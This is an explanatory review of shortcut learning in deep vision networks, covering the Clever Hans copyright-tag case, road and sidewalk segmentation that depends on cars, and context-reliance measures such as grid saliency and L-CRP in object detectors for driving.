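# Unintended features in deep networks for driving and medical screening

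## How deep networks locate objects and come to use unintended features

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "pedestrian", by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers choose the layout of the layers, but a training procedure uses labelled examples to set the layers' parameters, often many millions of numbers. Makers of automated vehicles use such networks to find people, cars and road surface in camera images, and hospitals use them to look for signs of disease in medical images.

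People cannot tell from these networks' outputs or parameters which features of an image, meaning which patterns in it, produced a given prediction. A network can therefore score well in testing by using an unintended feature, one that improves its predictions on the training data but that its designers did not intend it to use. If that feature later stops correlating with the right answer, the network fails, often with no sign of the problem in its earlier scores. Researchers call this problem shortcut learning.

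### From pixels to a class, a box or a mask

A digital image is a grid of brightness values, or three grids if it is in colour. Each unit in a network's first layer multiplies the values in a small patch by a set of parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, for instance one that replaces negative results with zero. Most image networks have been convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of parameters across the whole picture, so a unit tuned to vertical edges responds to them wherever they are. Each later layer does the same kind of arithmetic on the results of the layer before it. Early layers tend to respond to edges and corners, and later ones to larger arrangements such as a wheel or a face. Each number in the last layers depends on a large part of the picture, so the network's output about an object also depends on the object's surroundings.

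A network's final layer determines the form of its output. A classifier produces one score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Object localization, which means finding where something is in an image, is commonly done by a detector or a segmentation network. For each of many candidate positions, a detector produces four numbers that give the position and size of a box, along with class scores for what the box contains. A later step usually discards boxes that duplicate a better one. A segmentation network gives each pixel its own class scores, and the pixels whose highest score is for "road" make up the road mask.

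Researchers grade a predicted box or mask by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. IoU runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the true box measures 10 by 10 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 5 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 50 pixels, the combined area is 150, and the IoU is 0.33. Many benchmarks require an IoU of at least 0.5 and would count this box as a miss, although it covers half the object.

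For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a disease, a common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two patients with the disease score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who has the disease with one who doesn't, and the patient with the disease scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Neither measure depends on how the network arrived at its answer.

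### Why training rewards any predictive feature

Training starts from random parameters. The network makes predictions on labelled images, a loss function measures how far those predictions are from the labels, and an optimiser adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, write the goal as finding the parameters θ that minimise E[L(f(x; θ), y)], where x is an image, y its label, f the network's output, L the loss and E the average over the training data. The expression has no term for where in the image the information came from, so the network learns to use features that lower the average loss, whether they are the shape of a lung or a scratch on the lens.

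An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Let some cue appear in 95% of positive images and 5% of negative ones, and let the test set contain 1,000 of each. A rule that looks only at the cue gets 950 positives and 950 negatives right, an accuracy of 95%. Now take the same rule to a place where the cue is independent of the label, say because it appears in half of all images of either kind. The rule gets 500 positives and 500 negatives right, which is 50%, no better than a coin. (With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the result is 50% however common the cue is.)

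Access to a genuine sign of disease does not generally protect a network from relying on the cue. Suppose the sign gives the right answer 90% of the time and errs independently of the cue. Among the 2,000 test images, there will be about 190 where the cue is right and the sign wrong, and about 90 where the sign is right and the cue wrong. The most accurate rule that combines the two therefore follows the cue whenever they conflict. It scores 95%, but falls to 50% in the new place, as the cue-only rule does. A network that ignored the cue would have scored 90% in both places, but would have ranked as the worse of the two in training. The best rule would follow the sign only if the sign were more reliable than the cue.

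### Clever Hans and the copyright tag

The standard comparison for a network that uses unintended features is Hans, a horse that the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited around Germany in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to add, multiply, tell the time and read, and he answered by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a veterinarian, a circus manager and the director of Berlin's zoo, concluded that no trick was involved. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied who asked the questions, whether that person knew the answer, and whether Hans could see them. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst noticed that people unintentionally tensed as the taps approached the correct number and relaxed when Hans reached it, which signaled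 him to stop. Critics have objected that Pfungst never managed to produce wrong answers on demand by giving the signal at the wrong moment.

Applying this sort of test to an image classifier requires some idea of which cue to remove, and an attribution map can suggest one. An attribution map, also called a heat map or saliency map, scores each input pixel by its estimated contribution to one particular prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a widely used method, divides the output score backwards through the layers until every pixel has a portion, and the portions add up to the original score. If a "horse" score of 4 breaks down into 3 for the lower left corner and 1 for everything else, most of the evidence for a horse was in that corner. Pixels that count against the class can receive negative portions. Other methods measure how the output changes when someone alters or covers part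 of the picture. These maps show where the evidence was, but the viewer still has to work out what about that place mattered, and experiments are needed to find out how far people can trust the maps.

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used relevance propagation to find a Clever Hans among image classifiers, as reported in *Analyzing Classifiers*. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) gave a fuller account in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The work examined two classifiers using PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs on which research groups compared their classifiers for twenty kinds of object. One was a deep network. The other was a Fisher vector model, an older technique that describes small patches of the image by fixed formulas, summarises the descriptions statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The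 two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision (a ranking score out of 100) of 81.60 for the deep network and 80.45 for the Fisher vector model.

In the heat maps, the deep network's highest scores lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's lay in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the pictures had come from an automatic crawl of Flickr, and neither the competition's organisers nor its participants noticed the tags for many years. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".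 This reverse demonstration, which Pfungst lacked, is stronger evidence than the heat map alone that the model relied on the tag.

However, the edits only demonstrate the tag's effect on individual pictures, and the tag appears in a fifth of the horse images, so it cannot explain all of the model's score. Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped the heat maps by similarity, using a method they call spectral relevance analysis, and found that the model identified horses in four ways: from a horse and rider, from the tag in upright pictures, from the tag in wide pictures, and from hurdles and other equipment at riding competitions.

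The model that read the tag was not a deep network, but the same analysis also found an unintended feature in the deep network. To make the pictures square, the researchers had filled the margins by repeating the border pixels. Around aeroplanes this produced smooth bands of blue, which the network had come to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the filling strongly affected its output. Manual inspection of heat maps for all twenty classes had not revealed this reliance on the bands. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a deep network trained to tell horse pictures from a large general collection also picked up the copyright tag, along with bars, grids and fences.

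It is less certain why the first deep network ignored the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues credit its earlier training on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection that includes zebras and sorrel horses. They also note that the Fisher vector model describes regions of the image separately, which makes a fixed mark in one corner easy to exploit. Bach and colleagues put more weight on the network's depth and higher overall accuracy. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, because the two classifiers differed in both design and training data.

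### What counts as a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) defined a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but will "fail to transfer to more challenging testing conditions". Most later work uses this definition. They distinguished shortcuts from overfitting, in which a rule fits the training images but fails on new images from the same source. Researchers routinely hold back part of their data to catch overfitting, but this check doesn't detect a shortcut because the held-back images contain the same cue as the rest. An external test, which uses data from a place, device or period that did not supply training data, can expose the shortcut if the cue behaves differently there.

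"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the shapes could appear in the other positions, because it had learned to classify them by location. Classifying by shape would have solved the training task equally well, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Training on those pictures alone could not determine which of these rules people intended. Whether a feature counts as unintended therefore depends on the network's purpose. For someone who only wanted to sort the PASCAL VOC pictures, the copyright tag was a good clue.

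Researchers only partly understand why a network learns one rule rather than another when several fit the data. Geirhos and colleagues name the network's architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimiser as factors. A convolutional design would have blocked the location rule in the star example, and the usual loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes a general "simplicity bias", a tendency to learn whatever is easiest. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) attempts to define "easy" more precisely. Its analysis, worked out mainly for simplified linear networks, separates how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is to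 training. Shortcut features were less predictive but more available, and they contributed more to the output than other features. If this holds for full-sized networks, the arithmetic given earlier is too optimistic, because a network could rely on a cue even when the data contain a more reliable sign.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proves that computing each parameter update from the whole training set favours shortcuts, while computing it from small random batches favours the strictly correct features. The proof assumes that a network contains separate subnetworks for separate features. Networks are already normally trained with small batches and still learn shortcuts, so small batches are hardly a sufficient remedy.

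### Context, group disparity and opacity

Context, meaning everything in an image apart from the object that the network has to locate, is often informative. People use it too. Geirhos and colleagues point out that human observers react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, but are affected much less than networks when those surroundings are missing. The Fisher vector model recognised boats mostly by the water below them, and when Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it an image of a shipwreck on land, it classified the image as an aeroplane. This reliance on water might never do any harm if the model were used with a camera fixed above a harbour, but it would be a shortcut in a boatyard. Bach and colleagues measured the use of context by dividing the average positive relevance of pixels outside an object's box by the average inside it, so a ratio of 2 means that a background pixel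 counted, on average, twice as much as a pixel in the box. A high ratio shows that a classifier relies on context, but whether that context is a shortcut depends on the images the classifier will later be given and on what it does when object and surroundings disagree.

Reliance on an unintended feature is also different from group disparity, a difference in error rates between groups of people, whatever its cause. The two can coincide. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool at Amazon, trained on past decisions, that favoured men and could infer an applicant's sex from the name of a women's college even without the applicant's name. But suppose that a network uses only the tumour, as intended, and misses 10% of tumours in one group and 20% in another because the second group's tissue hides them better. This disparity involves no shortcut, so removing a cue would not reduce it. Conversely,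 if a network relies on a cue that is equally common in both groups, losing the cue can raise error rates equally in both. Geirhos and colleagues accept that only some unfair decisions stem from shortcuts, although they stretch the term to cover networks that fit the majority and have high error rates for everyone else, which need not involve an unintended feature.

Opacity is different from bias, if bias means a systematic tendency to err in one direction or against one group. The cue-only rule in the invented example is a single line that anybody can read, yet it is completely biased towards its cue. An opaque network with millions of parameters may rely on exactly the features its designers intended, but nobody can tell by looking at the parameters. Because people can't read the network's rule, they have to experiment, either by changing a suspected feature and watching the output or by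 testing the network on cases where that feature and the label don't occur together.

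## Road and sidewalk segmentation that depends on the presence of cars

A vehicle that steers by camera must distinguish road pixels from sidewalk pixels. The two surfaces often look alike, but cars are usually on the road, so a segmentation network can lower its training loss by using cars as evidence of where the road is. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, tested for this by erasing cars from photographs and checking whether a network still labelled the ground correctly.

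### Removing one object at a time

Shetty and colleagues trained UperNet, a convolutional segmentation network, on ADE20k, a public collection of labelled indoor and outdoor photographs, to recognise 140 classes. To remove an object, they slightly widened its outline from the human-drawn labels, blanked out everything inside and had a separate network fill the hole with plausible background, a technique called in-painting. They then ran UperNet on the original and edited pictures and compared how well it segmented the rest of the scene. They removed 90 kinds of object, excluding large background classes such as sky and road. They also excluded any object that covered 30% or more of the picture, because the in-painting network would have had to invent most of the scene.

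For a class i and a removed object j, their measure is

AR(i, j) = (number of images in which |ΔIoU| ≥ α) ÷ (number of images that contain both i and j)

where ΔIoU is the change in class i's IoU after the removal of j, and α is a threshold for counting the change as an effect. Suppose 200 photographs contain both a road and a car, and removing the car shifts the road's IoU by at least α in 42 of them. AR(road, car) is then 0.21. The vertical bars mean that improvements count as well as losses. Most removals that had an effect made the segmentation worse, but removing an armchair, for example, helped UperNet segment the remaining chairs and sofas.

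Removing cars affected the segmentation of the road in 21% of images and of the sidewalk in 22%. In one example, UperNet labelled part of a road as sidewalk once the car was gone, although the scene had no sidewalk. Some of the errors were far from the edited region. Such dependence is not always a fault. For example, removing a plant affected the segmentation of its pot in 50% of images, often because UperNet relabelled the pot as a trash can, and an empty pot looks somewhat like a trash can. But removing cars does not make a road look like something else, and Shetty and colleagues warned that the dependence on cars could be catastrophic in a self-driving car.

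The researchers found similar behaviour in a network that only names the objects in a photograph. It gave one picture a score of 4.67 for "keyboard" after they removed the keyboard, but only 1.99 when they left the keyboard in place and removed the monitors. In more than 90% of images, it gave "mouse" a higher score when they removed the mouse than when they kept the mouse and removed some other object. Its average precision for "mouse" was still 0.88, because a computer mouse usually appears with a keyboard and monitor in ordinary photographs.

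Other segmentation networks also depended on cars. In the supplement to the conference version of the paper, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2019) reported the same test on four more networks, all with convolutional encoders, which extract features from the image. Removing cars affected the segmentation of the sidewalk in 18% to 22% of images. The network with the highest overall IoU of the four was affected most often, so choosing a network by that measure would not have avoided the problem.

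### Whether the editing causes the errors

In-painting can leave smears or odd textures, and UperNet might have responded to these instead of to the missing car. Shetty and colleagues replied that the effects were concentrated in particular pairs of classes. Most removals did not affect most classes, whereas editing errors should have appeared after every kind of removal. But cars stand on or beside the road, so a badly filled hole where a car used to be would spoil part of the road or kerb and leave the sky and buildings intact. Such errors would also produce effects concentrated in the car–road and car–sidewalk pairs.

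Shetty and colleagues addressed the objection more directly with a control experiment. They flipped the car's outline from left to right and in-painted that area instead, so the image still contained the car but had a filled hole of the same shape and size. UperNet's output was virtually identical to its output on the original image. However, they showed this for only two images, one with a car and one with a sign, and gave no count over the whole test set.

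They also used only one in-painting network. For *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which compares how people and AI models describe scenes, researchers remade all 1,306 edited scenes with an in-painting network of a different design, and their main finding held. The same check would have helped here. Editing can also hide a network's dependence on cars. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) points out that effects outside an object's outline can still imply that the object is there. If a car's shadow stays on the asphalt, a network could go on using it, and the 21% and 22% would be underestimates.

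Unedited photographs avoid these problems. Shetty and colleagues divided 407 of them into 258 with cars and 149 without. UperNet's IoU for road was 0.86 with cars and 0.68 without, and its IoU for sidewalk was 0.67 with cars and 0.40 without. These gaps are consistent with the network relying on cars, but scenes without cars may differ in other ways. They may include more park paths, farm tracks and pedestrian squares, which even a person might find hard to label. Their sidewalks may also take up less of the picture, and an error of a few pixels along the edge lowers the IoU of a small region more than that of a large one.

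Comparisons between different sets of photographs can easily mislead. In *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection*, Vonder Haar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) tested a detector of emergency vehicles on sets of 43 images. It found 63% of the vehicles in an ordinary test set and 83% in a set whose images all contained a building. They concluded that buildings largely contributed to correct detections. Yet the detector found only 66% in a set whose images all contained both a building and a person. The presence of people may have offset the benefit of buildings, but with so few images, the sets may instead have differed in difficulty.

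Editing a photograph keeps the scene the same but can introduce artefacts. Comparing unedited photographs avoids this problem, but the scenes differ. Since the results of both methods agree, it is reasonable to conclude that UperNet used cars to separate road from sidewalk. It is much less clear how much of the 0.27 drop in sidewalk IoU this caused.

### Training on images with objects removed

Shetty and colleagues tried to repair the network by adding edited photographs to its training data, so that the data also included roads without their cars. When they picked the objects to remove at random, UperNet's average IoU over all classes fell from 0.377 to 0.320, because these were often beds, sofas and mountains, which are too large to in-paint well. The best version more often removed classes that the network already segmented easily, and penalised it for predicting the removed class where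 the object had been. Its average IoU was 0.385, slightly better than without the edited images.

| | Original UperNet | Trained with objects removed |
|---|---|---|
| Road affected by removing cars | 21% of images | 9% |
| Sidewalk affected by removing cars | 22% of images | 14% |
| Road IoU, photographs with cars | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Road IoU, photographs without cars | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Sidewalk IoU, photographs with cars | 0.67 | 0.65 |
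| Sidewalk IoU, photographs without cars | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The drop from 21% to 9% probably overstates the improvement, because the same in-painting method produced both the training and test images, and the network may partly have learned to tolerate the regions it filled in. The results on unedited photographs are better evidence and show a smaller improvement. The difference between scenes with and without cars shrank from 0.18 to 0.14 for road and from 0.27 to 0.19 for sidewalk, and 0.02 of the sidewalk reduction came from doing worse on photographs with cars. Over two thirds of each gap remained. Some of that may be due to continued reliance on cars, and some to harder scenes, which no change in training on cars would fix. Still, the network improved on road and sidewalk only where cars were absent, which suggests that at least part of the original gap came from relying on them.

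Another experiment used only the car, road and sidewalk classes. Shetty and colleagues trained UperNet on the 3,317 images that contained at least two of these classes and tested it on images that contained just one. Its IoU was 0.52, against 0.67 for a network trained on all the images, and adding edited images to the smaller training set raised it to 0.65. Lack of variety in context may have caused the original drop, but so may the size of the training set, which was a third smaller. IoU also fell on images with several of the classes, from 0.80 to 0.71. With edited images added, the network trained on the smaller set did better overall than the one trained on everything, by 0.82 to 0.74. Context does not obviously explain this, and it may mean that scores varied a good deal between training runs.

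### Searching for the context that a prediction needs

Object removal only tests objects that somebody has thought to remove and labelled well enough to cut out. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, instead had a computer search for the context that mattered. Grid saliency produces an attribution map for one segmented object at a time. It keeps the object's own pixels, replaces everything else with a flat colour, and then looks for the smallest part of the surroundings that must return for the network to be as confident of the object's class as it was originally. In symbols, it looks for the mask M that minimises

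λ‖M‖₁ + average over the object of max(f(x) − f(x_M), 0)

Here M has a value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible) for each cell of a coarse grid, and ‖M‖₁ is the sum of those values. x is the original picture, x_M is the picture with only the object and the context in M visible, and f is the network's score for the class at each pixel of the object. The first term penalises revealing context, the second penalises a drop in the score below its original level, and λ sets the balance between them. If the network can recognise the object from its own pixels alone, the best mask is empty.

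Hoyer and colleagues first tested grid saliency on pictures with a bias they had planted. They generated handwritten digits on textured backgrounds and tied one texture, in either the top or bottom half of the picture, to one digit. Networks trained on these pictures did worse on that digit when the texture appeared equally often with all digits, so they had learned to rely on the texture. Over 90% of the context that grid saliency marked was in the half with that texture. Three methods that calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel scored about 50%, which is chance level.

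They then applied grid saliency to the network DeepLabv3+, using 500 street scenes from Cityscapes, a set of photographs taken from a car in European cities. When the network correctly labelled the rider of a bicycle or motorcycle, bicycles made up 22% of the important context and buildings 11%. When it mistook a rider for a pedestrian, bicycles made up 10% and buildings 24%. For pedestrians, bicycles made up 3% of the important context when the network labelled them correctly and 18% when it mistook them for riders. In one picture, the network labelled the head, shoulders and arms of someone pushing a stroller as a rider, and the important context included the stroller's handles, which resemble a bicycle's.

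These figures show which context went with each error, but not that the context caused it. A rider whose bicycle is mostly out of view may be hard to recognise for several reasons. Hoyer and colleagues found stronger evidence of a cause in a photograph from another collection. A network labelled a cow on a road as a horse, but labelled it correctly when they blanked out the surroundings.

Grid saliency also differs from object removal in that it looks for context sufficient for a prediction, while removal tests whether an object is necessary. Suppose a network can recognise a road from either a parked car or a traffic sign. Removing only the car would change nothing, so the AR measure would register no dependence, but grid saliency could mark either object as sufficient. Object removal has the advantage of more realistic images, because it in-paints the scene, whereas grid saliency can leave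 an object surrounded by flat colour, unlike anything in the training data. The published figures for correct and mistaken labels on Cityscapes cover people, vehicles and poles, so they do not test whether DeepLabv3+ needed cars to recognise a road. Road did make up 39% of the important context for correctly labelled cars, which shows the association in the other direction.

### Tests from 2026

The experiments on UperNet and DeepLabv3+ did not establish to what extent a correlation in the training data produces this kind of error. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) varied that correlation while keeping the number of training images fixed. They placed land birds and water birds on backgrounds of land or water. Bird type and background were unrelated in one training set and matched 95% of the time in the other. The test images included every combination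 in equal numbers.

With a convolutional encoder, the stronger correlation raised the share of bird pixels labeled as the wrong kind of bird from 5.7% to 12.6%, while the share labeled as background rose only from 2.6% to 4.0%. The network usually found the bird but mislabeled its kind, much as UperNet could find the ground but label a road as a sidewalk. A transformer encoder, a newer design that directly relates distant parts of an image, had the same weakness, with wrong labels rising from 6.1% to 10.0%. Neither giving more weight to the groups with the highest loss nor mixing up the backgrounds during training removed the effect. Achara and colleagues found a similar pattern for cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors, but they acknowledge that their two-class tests are much simpler than real uses.

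Larger and more varied training sets may not solve this problem. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) edited the colour, material, size and position of objects in everyday photographs and tested 13 segmentation models. The models that accept any class name as text had trained on very large collections but handled changes of size and position no better than models with a fixed list of classes. Moving an object also changes its relation to its surroundings, although this test does not isolate one piece of context the way erasing a car does.

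Researchers now apply object removal to vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and text and produce driving actions. *What Do They See?* (2026) uses a separate copy of each street scene for every object in it, with that object in-painted away. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* describes the same kind of edit on scenes for three driving models, with people checking the outlines by hand before the removal. These tests examine what a vehicle does when an object disappears. They don't measure road masks, so they don't show whether the segmentation networks in current vehicles still confuse road and sidewalk on an empty street.

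## Object detectors that use an object's surroundings

A detector puts a box around each object it finds, but the class score for that box also depends on pixels outside the box. Shetty and colleagues measured this kind of dependence by erasing objects from pictures. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) looked for it inside the network. Their method, L-CRP, splits the evidence for one detected object into distinct visual patterns and shows where each one is in the picture, including any in the object's surroundings.

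They applied L-CRP to four networks. Two were the detectors YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, both trained on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. The other two were segmentation networks, a DeepLabV3+ trained on PASCAL VOC 2012 and a UNet trained on the Cityscapes street scenes.

### Why a detector's heat map mostly redraws its box

An attribution map can be surprising for a classifier because the classifier's output contains no position, as when the relevance for "horse" lay in the corner of a picture. A detector already outputs a box for each object it detects. Most of the evidence for a sheep is normally on the sheep, so a heat map for the sheep's box mostly highlights the area inside it.

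The resemblance is even closer in segmentation. The heat map for a bus is the sum of the heat maps for every pixel the network labelled "bus". Much of the evidence for each pixel lies near that pixel, so the sum tends to take the shape of the mask. In one example from DeepLabV3+, the heat map covered the whole bus.

Adding everything together also hides which patterns the network responded to. For the same bus, the two most relevant patterns L-CRP identified were wheels and the yellow and black of a school bus. In a picture of a horse at a jump, the method isolated a pattern of vertical bars and located it on the hurdle.

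### From one box's score to a heat map for one concept

L-CRP starts from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the copyright tag in the horse pictures. Working backwards from the output, it divides the relevance R_j of each neuron j among the neurons i that feed into it:

R(i←j) = (z_ij ÷ z_j) × R_j

Here z_ij is neuron i's contribution to neuron j, and z_j is the sum of all contributions to neuron j. If neuron j has 6 units of relevance and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the first input gets 4 units and the second gets 2. Each input neuron adds up the shares it gets from all the neurons it feeds. The same step repeats for each earlier layer until the relevance reaches the pixels.

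Contributions can also be negative, which makes the basic rule unstable. With contributions of 3 and −2, z_j is 1, and the 6 units become shares of 18 and −12. Maps can therefore be very noisy when large opposing contributions nearly cancel. A common variant, the z⁺ rule, counts only positive contributions and would give all 6 units to the first input. Dreyer and colleagues used it for most of their heat maps.

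The next ingredient is concept relevance propagation (CRP), an earlier method by several of the same researchers. The units of a convolutional layer that share one set of parameters form a channel, and CRP treats each channel as one concept. To map a concept c, it keeps only the relevance in that channel during the backward pass:

R(i←j | c) = (z_ij ÷ z_j) × δ_jc × R_j

The factor δ_jc is 1 if neuron j belongs to channel c and 0 otherwise. Below the chosen layer, the relevance spreads back to the pixels as usual. To find out what a channel responds to, researchers collect the pictures in which it was most relevant, crop them to the relevant part and look for what they have in common. A person has to decide what the pattern represents, such as "dog".

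L-CRP adds a starting point suited to localization. For a detector, it begins with the class score of a single box and sets the relevance of every other box and class to zero. For a segmentation network, it begins with one unit of relevance at each pixel where the chosen class has the highest score.

Suppose a detector gives a box a score of 8 for "frisbee". The backward pass starts with those 8 units. At a late layer, 5 of them might be in a channel for round discs, 2 in a channel for dogs and 1 elsewhere. Sending only the dog channel's 2 units back to the pixels produces a map of where the image contains dog evidence for this frisbee.

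Looking at which channels are most active would be simpler, but a dog channel is active whenever there is a dog in the picture, whether or not it affects the frisbee's score. Dreyer and colleagues compared the two approaches by switching off channels one by one, from the highest ranked down, and measuring how quickly the output fell. It fell faster when they ranked channels by relevance. On a scale where higher means faster, one relevance rule scored 4.90 for the UNet and 1.34 for YOLOv6, compared with 3.03 and 0.83 for ranking by peak activation.

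### How much of a concept lies outside the box

Because L-CRP locates each concept, it can also measure how much of that concept belongs to the surroundings. The context score of a concept is the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object's box, or outside its mask in segmentation, averaged over n detections:

C = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (positive relevance outside the box ÷ all positive relevance)

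If a concept has 10 units of positive relevance in a picture and 4 of them lie outside the box, its score for that picture is 0.4. A score of 0 means all of the positive relevance was inside the box, and 1 means all of it was outside. Background in the corners of a box counts as inside, so the score can understate a detector's use of context.

The score has to be calculated separately for each class because the same channel can respond to part of the object in one class and part of the surroundings in another. For example, one YOLOv6 channel responded to wavy textures in the feathers of birds, the water around boats and the blankets on beds. Some of the channels that YOLOv6 used for "person" responded to kites, horses, beaches or surfboards in splashing water.

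Dreyer and colleagues checked the scores by altering the backgrounds of 60 detections. They used grey, random colours and two kinds of noise, each at full strength and blended half and half with the original. They then calculated how much each concept's relevance changed:

S = average of |R − R′| ÷ max(|R|, |R′|)

R is the concept's relevance with the original background and R′ is its relevance with the altered one. If relevance falls from 5 units to 2, S is 0.6. If the context score is accurate, concepts with a high C should also have a high S. The correlation between C and S was 0.55 for the UNet, 0.68 for DeepLabV3+, 0.80 for YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6.

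The average deviation between C and S (a root mean square, which gives large differences more weight) was 0.17. When the researchers calculated C from plain activations, the deviation was 0.40, although the correlations were only slightly lower, at 0.50 to 0.71. Activations therefore put the concepts in roughly the right order but overestimated the concepts' use of context. For example, a channel for giraffe skin was active on every giraffe in the picture, so for any one giraffe's box, its activity on the others counted as background.

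S measures a change in relevance, not in the detector's output, so a high value does not show that the detector would miss the object without its surroundings. The correlation was lowest for the UNet, the only one of the four networks trained on street scenes. That UNet performed poorly, with a mean IoU of 35.1%, so the result may not hold for better networks.

### Dogs and frisbees, people and surfboards

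Dreyer and colleagues intervened on particular concepts to test whether context changed a detector's output. L-CRP had shown that YOLOv6 used dog channels when it detected frisbees. When they in-painted the dog in one photograph of a dog and a frisbee, YOLOv6 no longer detected the frisbee.

They then left the pictures unchanged and switched off the network's dog channels. The frisbee score fell by about 6% in pictures with a dog but hardly changed in pictures without one, so the drop did not come from general damage to the network.

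A 6% drop in the raw score is small. The detector converts this score to a confidence between 0 and 1, so if a raw score of 2 fell to 1.88, the confidence would fall from 0.88 to 0.87. A detector reports a box only if its confidence is above some threshold, so such a change matters only for objects that are already close to being missed. In-painting the dog removes all the information the network could get from it, including patterns in channels that nobody had identified as "dog", and can disturb the pixels around the frisbee. The missed frisbee shows that context can determine whether an object is detected, but the 6% drop is better evidence of how much the dog channels usually contribute.

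Dreyer and colleagues did the same with people and surfboards. Switching off person channels lowered the surfboard score more than switching off surfboard channels lowered the person score. Of the training pictures with a surfboard, 97% also contained a person, but only 5% of those with a person contained a surfboard. A person is therefore a very reliable cue for a surfboard, while YOLOv6 had to learn to detect people in many different surroundings. In four photographs, switching off three of a layer's 512 channels made YOLOv6 miss the surfboard.

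The co-occurrence rates are a plausible explanation for the asymmetry, but comparing two classes cannot establish it, because surfboards and people also differ in size, shape and number of examples. Achara and colleagues' controlled experiment with birds is stronger evidence on this point.

Another uncertainty is whether one channel corresponds to one concept. The channel for wavy textures responded to at least three different things, and information about dogs or people may be spread over many channels. Switching off three channels can therefore understate the effect of context by leaving some of it in place, or overstate it by removing something the network also uses to detect the object itself. YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 had also learned from everyday photographs, where people pose with surfboards and dogs catch frisbees, while a detector for driving learns from street scenes, which contain different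 associations.

### Removing the road and replacing the background

Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024), in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation*, trained a detector on Cityscapes and ran it twice on the same images, the second time with one kind of background removed during processing. Removing road, the most common background in driving pictures, reduced the share of labelled cars that the detector found from 76% to 65%. They call the difference between the two shares, here 0.11, the drop rate. The detector lost about one in seven of the cars it had found with the road present.

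In a related test, they set the network's early features to zero wherever there was road and, separately, wherever there was sky. Removing the road had a much larger effect, especially on small vehicles. A distant car covers few pixels, so more of the usable evidence may come from its surroundings.

The comparison with sky is inconclusive because cars touch the road and rarely touch the sky. Son and colleagues point out that the deeper layers of a convolutional network mix values from an object and its background. Erasing the road can also damage the features at a car's lower edge, which may account for some of the 11 points. The researchers also masked the road in an image from CARLA, a driving simulator, and a YOLOv8 detector then found one of the four vehicles instead of three. This agrees with the Cityscapes result, but it is a single image.

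The background that mattered differed between datasets. In KITTI, a collection of driving scenes from Karlsruhe, it was vegetation instead of road. Removing the vegetation made a detector miss 44% of the trains, but this was about eight of only 18 trains in the dataset.

Training can strengthen or weaken these associations. When Son and colleagues hid random parts of the training images, the associations with the background weakened, and the detector's score on artificially foggy Cityscapes images rose from 51.2 to 53.6. ALDI++, a method that trains a detector on foggy images to prepare it for fog, strengthened the associations. Son and colleagues suggest this happens because fog hides the objects, which leaves the background as the better evidence. If so, using the background in fog may be sensible, even though it makes the detector more dependent on familiar streets.

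In *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, the same researchers (Son, Almutairi and Kusari, 2025) later removed the whole street by cutting the road users out of Cityscapes images and blending them into unrelated photographs. They also tested a possible remedy called mask pooling. Ordinary max pooling shrinks a grid of features by keeping the largest value in each small window, even if the window straddles the edge of an object. Mask pooling uses an outline of the objects to determine whether the window is mostly object or mostly background, and then averages only the values from that part.

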